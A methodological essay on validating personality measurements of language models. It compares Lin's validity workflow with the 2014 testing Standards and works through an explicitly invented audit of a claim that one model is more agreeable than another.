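The validity-guided workflow of July 2025 turns the framework into six stages. Researchers define the claim, build and test the instrument, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the data, and limit their conclusions to what the evidence covers. If a stage fails, they may have to return to an earlier one.

Lin's workflow also calls for naming scores after the measured behaviour by default, for example "response-organization tendency". A label such as "conscientiousness-analogous response patterns" needs an explicit argument that the behaviour partly matches the human trait. Plain "conscientiousness" needs evidence that the instrument measures the same thing in models as in people.

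### Where the rules conflict

The 2014 Standards from AERA, APA and NCME require support for each proposition behind an interpretation, but not all five kinds of evidence for every test. Lin's framework calls for all five when the model itself is the object of study. The workflow is more flexible, requiring evidence about response processes for claims about a model's own behaviour but only recommending it when the model simulates people. For modest claims, the Standards' approach is easier to defend. A researcher who reports only that a model tends to give the same answer across many wordings makes no claim about how the model arrives at it, and so doesn't need evidence about that process.

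Lin wants researchers to establish reliability before they assess validity, but AERA, APA and NCME also allow them to infer reliability from successful prediction. If a score predicts its criterion well enough, it must be reliable enough for that purpose. This inference is sound, but it only helps when the prediction succeeds. With language models the prediction often fails, as in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, so Lin's order is safer here.

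Under the 2014 Standards, harm from using a test counts against a score's validity only if a flaw in the measurement causes it. Lin's workflow includes an audit for stereotyped outputs and consultation with affected communities. Both steps are good practice, but an accurate score can still cause harm, so it is clearer to report accuracy and harm separately.

The conflict over item wording has the largest practical effect. Lin advises against giving models well-known human items verbatim, because the models may have seen them in training. But under the 2014 Standards, substantially rewording a personality questionnaire can make it a different form of the test, so published averages for people may no longer apply. A researcher who wants to compare models with people therefore has to give the new items to a new human sample.

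### Matching the evidence to the claim

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* argues that more ambitious claims require more support. Lin gives an example of a claim that lacked it. Takemoto (2024) reported that GPT models had human-like ethical preferences, such as saving more lives. Oh and Demberg (2025) then changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the preferences reversed. Takemoto's data showed how the models answered under particular prompts, but not that they had stable moral preferences.

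The table sets out four claims in order of ambition. Each needs the checks in its own row and in the rows above it.

| Claim | Checks it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This prompt produced these answers | Exact model version, date, settings and prompt, the raw answers, and the number of runs | Whether another run or wording would give the same result |
| This model tends to answer this way | Repeat runs in fresh conversations, paraphrases, reversed answer options, and the range of settings the claim covers | Why the model answers this way |
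| This model has more of the trait than that one | Items that apply to models, balanced keying, a check on socially desirable answers, an interval for the difference, invariance between the models, and behaviour in separate conversations | Whether the difference extends to other versions or other models |
| This model has more of it than people do | A human sample with the same items and format, invariance strict enough to compare averages, and people's behaviour on the same tasks | Whether the trait works by the same process in both |

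The second claim doesn't need balanced keying, because a habit of agreeing is itself a way of answering. It becomes necessary once the researcher attributes the answers to a trait. A claim that a single model is highly agreeable needs most of the checks in the third row. It needs invariance only if "highly" means compared with other models or people.

For the fourth claim, Lin specifies threshold invariance as the usual standard. Questionnaire answers are ordered categories, not measurements on a continuous scale. The thresholds are the levels at which a respondent moves from one category to the next, for example from "neither accurate nor inaccurate" to "moderately accurate". Unequal thresholds distort a comparison of averages just as unequal intercepts do.

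### An invented audit of one claim

Suppose a paper reports that Model X is more agreeable than Model Y because X scored 4.3 and Y scored 3.8 on a questionnaire with eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones. All the numbers in this example are invented. To check the claim, another team tests fixed versions of both models through the developers' APIs, since chat websites can add memory or custom instructions. The team uses the default temperature and asks each item in a new conversation.

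| Check | Model X | Model Y | Difference (95% interval) | The interval reflects variation between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | 4.30 | 3.80 | 0.50 (0.41 to 0.59) | Runs |
| Five wordings | 4.22 | 3.72 | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.58) | Wordings |
| Reversed options | 4.18 | 3.71 | 0.47 (0.38 to 0.56) | Runs |
| Balanced items | 4.12 | 3.86 | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) | Items |
| Rated behaviour | 3.62 | 3.70 | −0.08 (−0.22 to 0.06) | Situations |

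**Repeat runs.** Each model takes the questionnaire 20 times. The standard deviation between runs is 0.12 for X and 0.15 for Y, so chance in a single run is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.50. Repeat runs would still be needed at a temperature of 0. Lin notes that answers can still change because of small numerical differences in the computation or unannounced model updates by the provider.

The team gives both models the original wording and four paraphrases, and reports all five results. The gap between the models ranges from 0.42 to 0.57, so publishing only the largest gap would exaggerate the difference. Lin therefore asks researchers to choose the main comparison in advance and to disclose the prompts they tried and abandoned.

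**Reversed options.** Listing the answer options in the opposite order hardly changes the gap.

**Balanced items.** The team extends the questionnaire to ten forward-keyed and ten reverse-keyed items. Before recoding, X averages 4.42 on the forward-keyed items and 2.18 on the reverse-keyed ones, and Y averages 3.76 and 2.04. X agrees more with both kinds, so part of its lead came from a tendency to agree with items regardless of content. Removing that tendency gives trait estimates of 3 + (4.42 − 2.18) / 2 = 4.12 for X and 3 + (3.76 − 2.04) / 2 = 3.86 for Y, which reduces the gap by almost half.

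The interval is now wider because it includes the uncertainty from the choice of items. When a study covers only a few models, Lin recommends this approach of comparing them item by item and treating the items as the sample. Here the gap has a standard deviation of 0.3 among items keyed in the same direction. When the team repeats the paraphrase and option-order checks with the 20 items, the gap stays between 0.2 and 0.3.

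**Invariance.** A formal test needs respondents who differ in the trait, and two models without personas do not provide them. The team therefore has each model play the same 500 characters and treats the two sets of answers as groups. Its factor model includes a separate factor for readiness to agree because the models are known to differ in that. CFI is 0.957 when only the structure is the same, 0.954 when the loadings are also equal, and 0.949 when the intercepts are equal too. Neither drop reaches the usual limit of 0.010, so the items seem to work the same way for both models. Strictly, this result applies only to the characters, and the team has to assume it also holds without personas.

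**A behavioural sample.** Balanced items can't remove a preference for socially approved answers, so X may just describe itself more favourably than Y does. To check, the team writes 40 requests from users who are grieving, rude, mistaken about a fact or arguing over a refund. Each model answers every request five times, in conversations without the questionnaire. Raters who don't know which model wrote a reply score how considerate it is from 1 to 5. Y's average is slightly higher, and the interval for the difference includes at most a trivial lead for X.

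The original claim fails this check, and the team has to narrow it to the models' self-descriptions:

*In the tested versions, in English, Model X described itself as more agreeable than Model Y by 0.26 points on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.12 to 0.40). Raters found no corresponding difference in how considerately the models replied to 40 requests.*

Lin's naming rule also requires a narrower name for the score than "agreeableness", such as "endorsement of agreeable self-descriptions". Lin treats comparisons of fewer than about five models as descriptive, so the result applies only to these two models, and the team can't conclude that one developer's models generally describe themselves as more agreeable than another's.

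Other failures would have limited the claim differently. If Y had come out ahead with the options reversed, the team could have reported a ranking only for a particular option order. If the loadings had differed, the team would have had to drop the score comparison.

### Whether 0.70 is a useful cut-off

Many studies accept a measure if its alpha is above 0.70, the lower end of the usual range for human instruments. According to Lin, many measurements of language models fall well below that range under realistic conditions. AERA, APA and NCME hold that the precision a score needs depends on the stakes. A decision that is hard to reverse needs a more precise score than one that other evidence will confirm or correct.

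A fixed reliability cut-off can be too strict for models, because reliability falls when respondents' scores are alike. A questionnaire with a typical error of 0.38 points has a reliability of 0.70 if people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7. If models' scores have a standard deviation of only 0.15, the typical error must be as small as 0.08 points to reach the same reliability.

The cut-off can also be too lenient, because response bias can raise alpha on one-sided scales. Lin prefers McDonald's omega because it does not assume that all items reflect the trait equally strongly. But omega can also be misleadingly high, as PaLM 62B's near-perfect values were.

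A genuine reliability of 0.70 still leaves many rankings uncertain. If scores and errors are normally distributed, two administrations of the test would put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about 75% of the time. With a reliability of 0.90, they would do so about 86% of the time.

A study of many models should still report reliability, preferably on a balanced scale, along with the average correlation between items keyed in the same direction and the average between items keyed in opposite directions. Two models are too few to estimate alpha, so for a comparison of two, the interval for their difference is more useful.

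### What the checks cost

Lin suggests between 5 and 100 runs, depending on how much a model's scores vary, or as many as it takes to narrow the 95% interval around the average to about ±0.2 points on a five-point scale. A model with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs would need 12 runs, and one with a standard deviation of 0.7 about 50. This precision is enough to show that a score is well above the midpoint, but not to compare similar models. If two averages are each uncertain by 0.2 points, their difference is uncertain by about 0.28, which is more than the gap of 0.26 in the invented audit.

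Running a questionnaire more times is cheap. The two models in the audit answer about 30,000 items in total, most of them for the invariance test. At 150 tokens (words or parts of words) per item and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, this would cost about $50. If the models also generated 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, it would cost about $350.

Human ratings cost more relative to the amount of data. Rating each of the 400 replies in the behavioural sample three times, at one minute per rating, would take 20 hours, or $300 at an assumed wage of $15 an hour. Writing good situations and checking that people understand the paraphrases the same way would take more time. A claim that compares models with people also needs a human sample large enough for an invariance test, usually several hundred respondents.

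AERA, APA and NCME accept that researchers may have to rely on less data when collecting it is expensive. This can justify a small human sample, but it hardly justifies giving a chatbot a questionnaire only once, since repeating it costs little.

Some of this work must be repeated, because evidence from one version of a model may not hold for the next. Lin calls this methodological half-life and proposes shared repositories of validated instruments, so that researchers can adapt existing tests to new models. A team can automate the questionnaire runs and repeat them after each update, but it needs new human ratings to renew a claim about behaviour. If it can't afford them, it can still publish the narrower claim about how the model answers the questionnaire.
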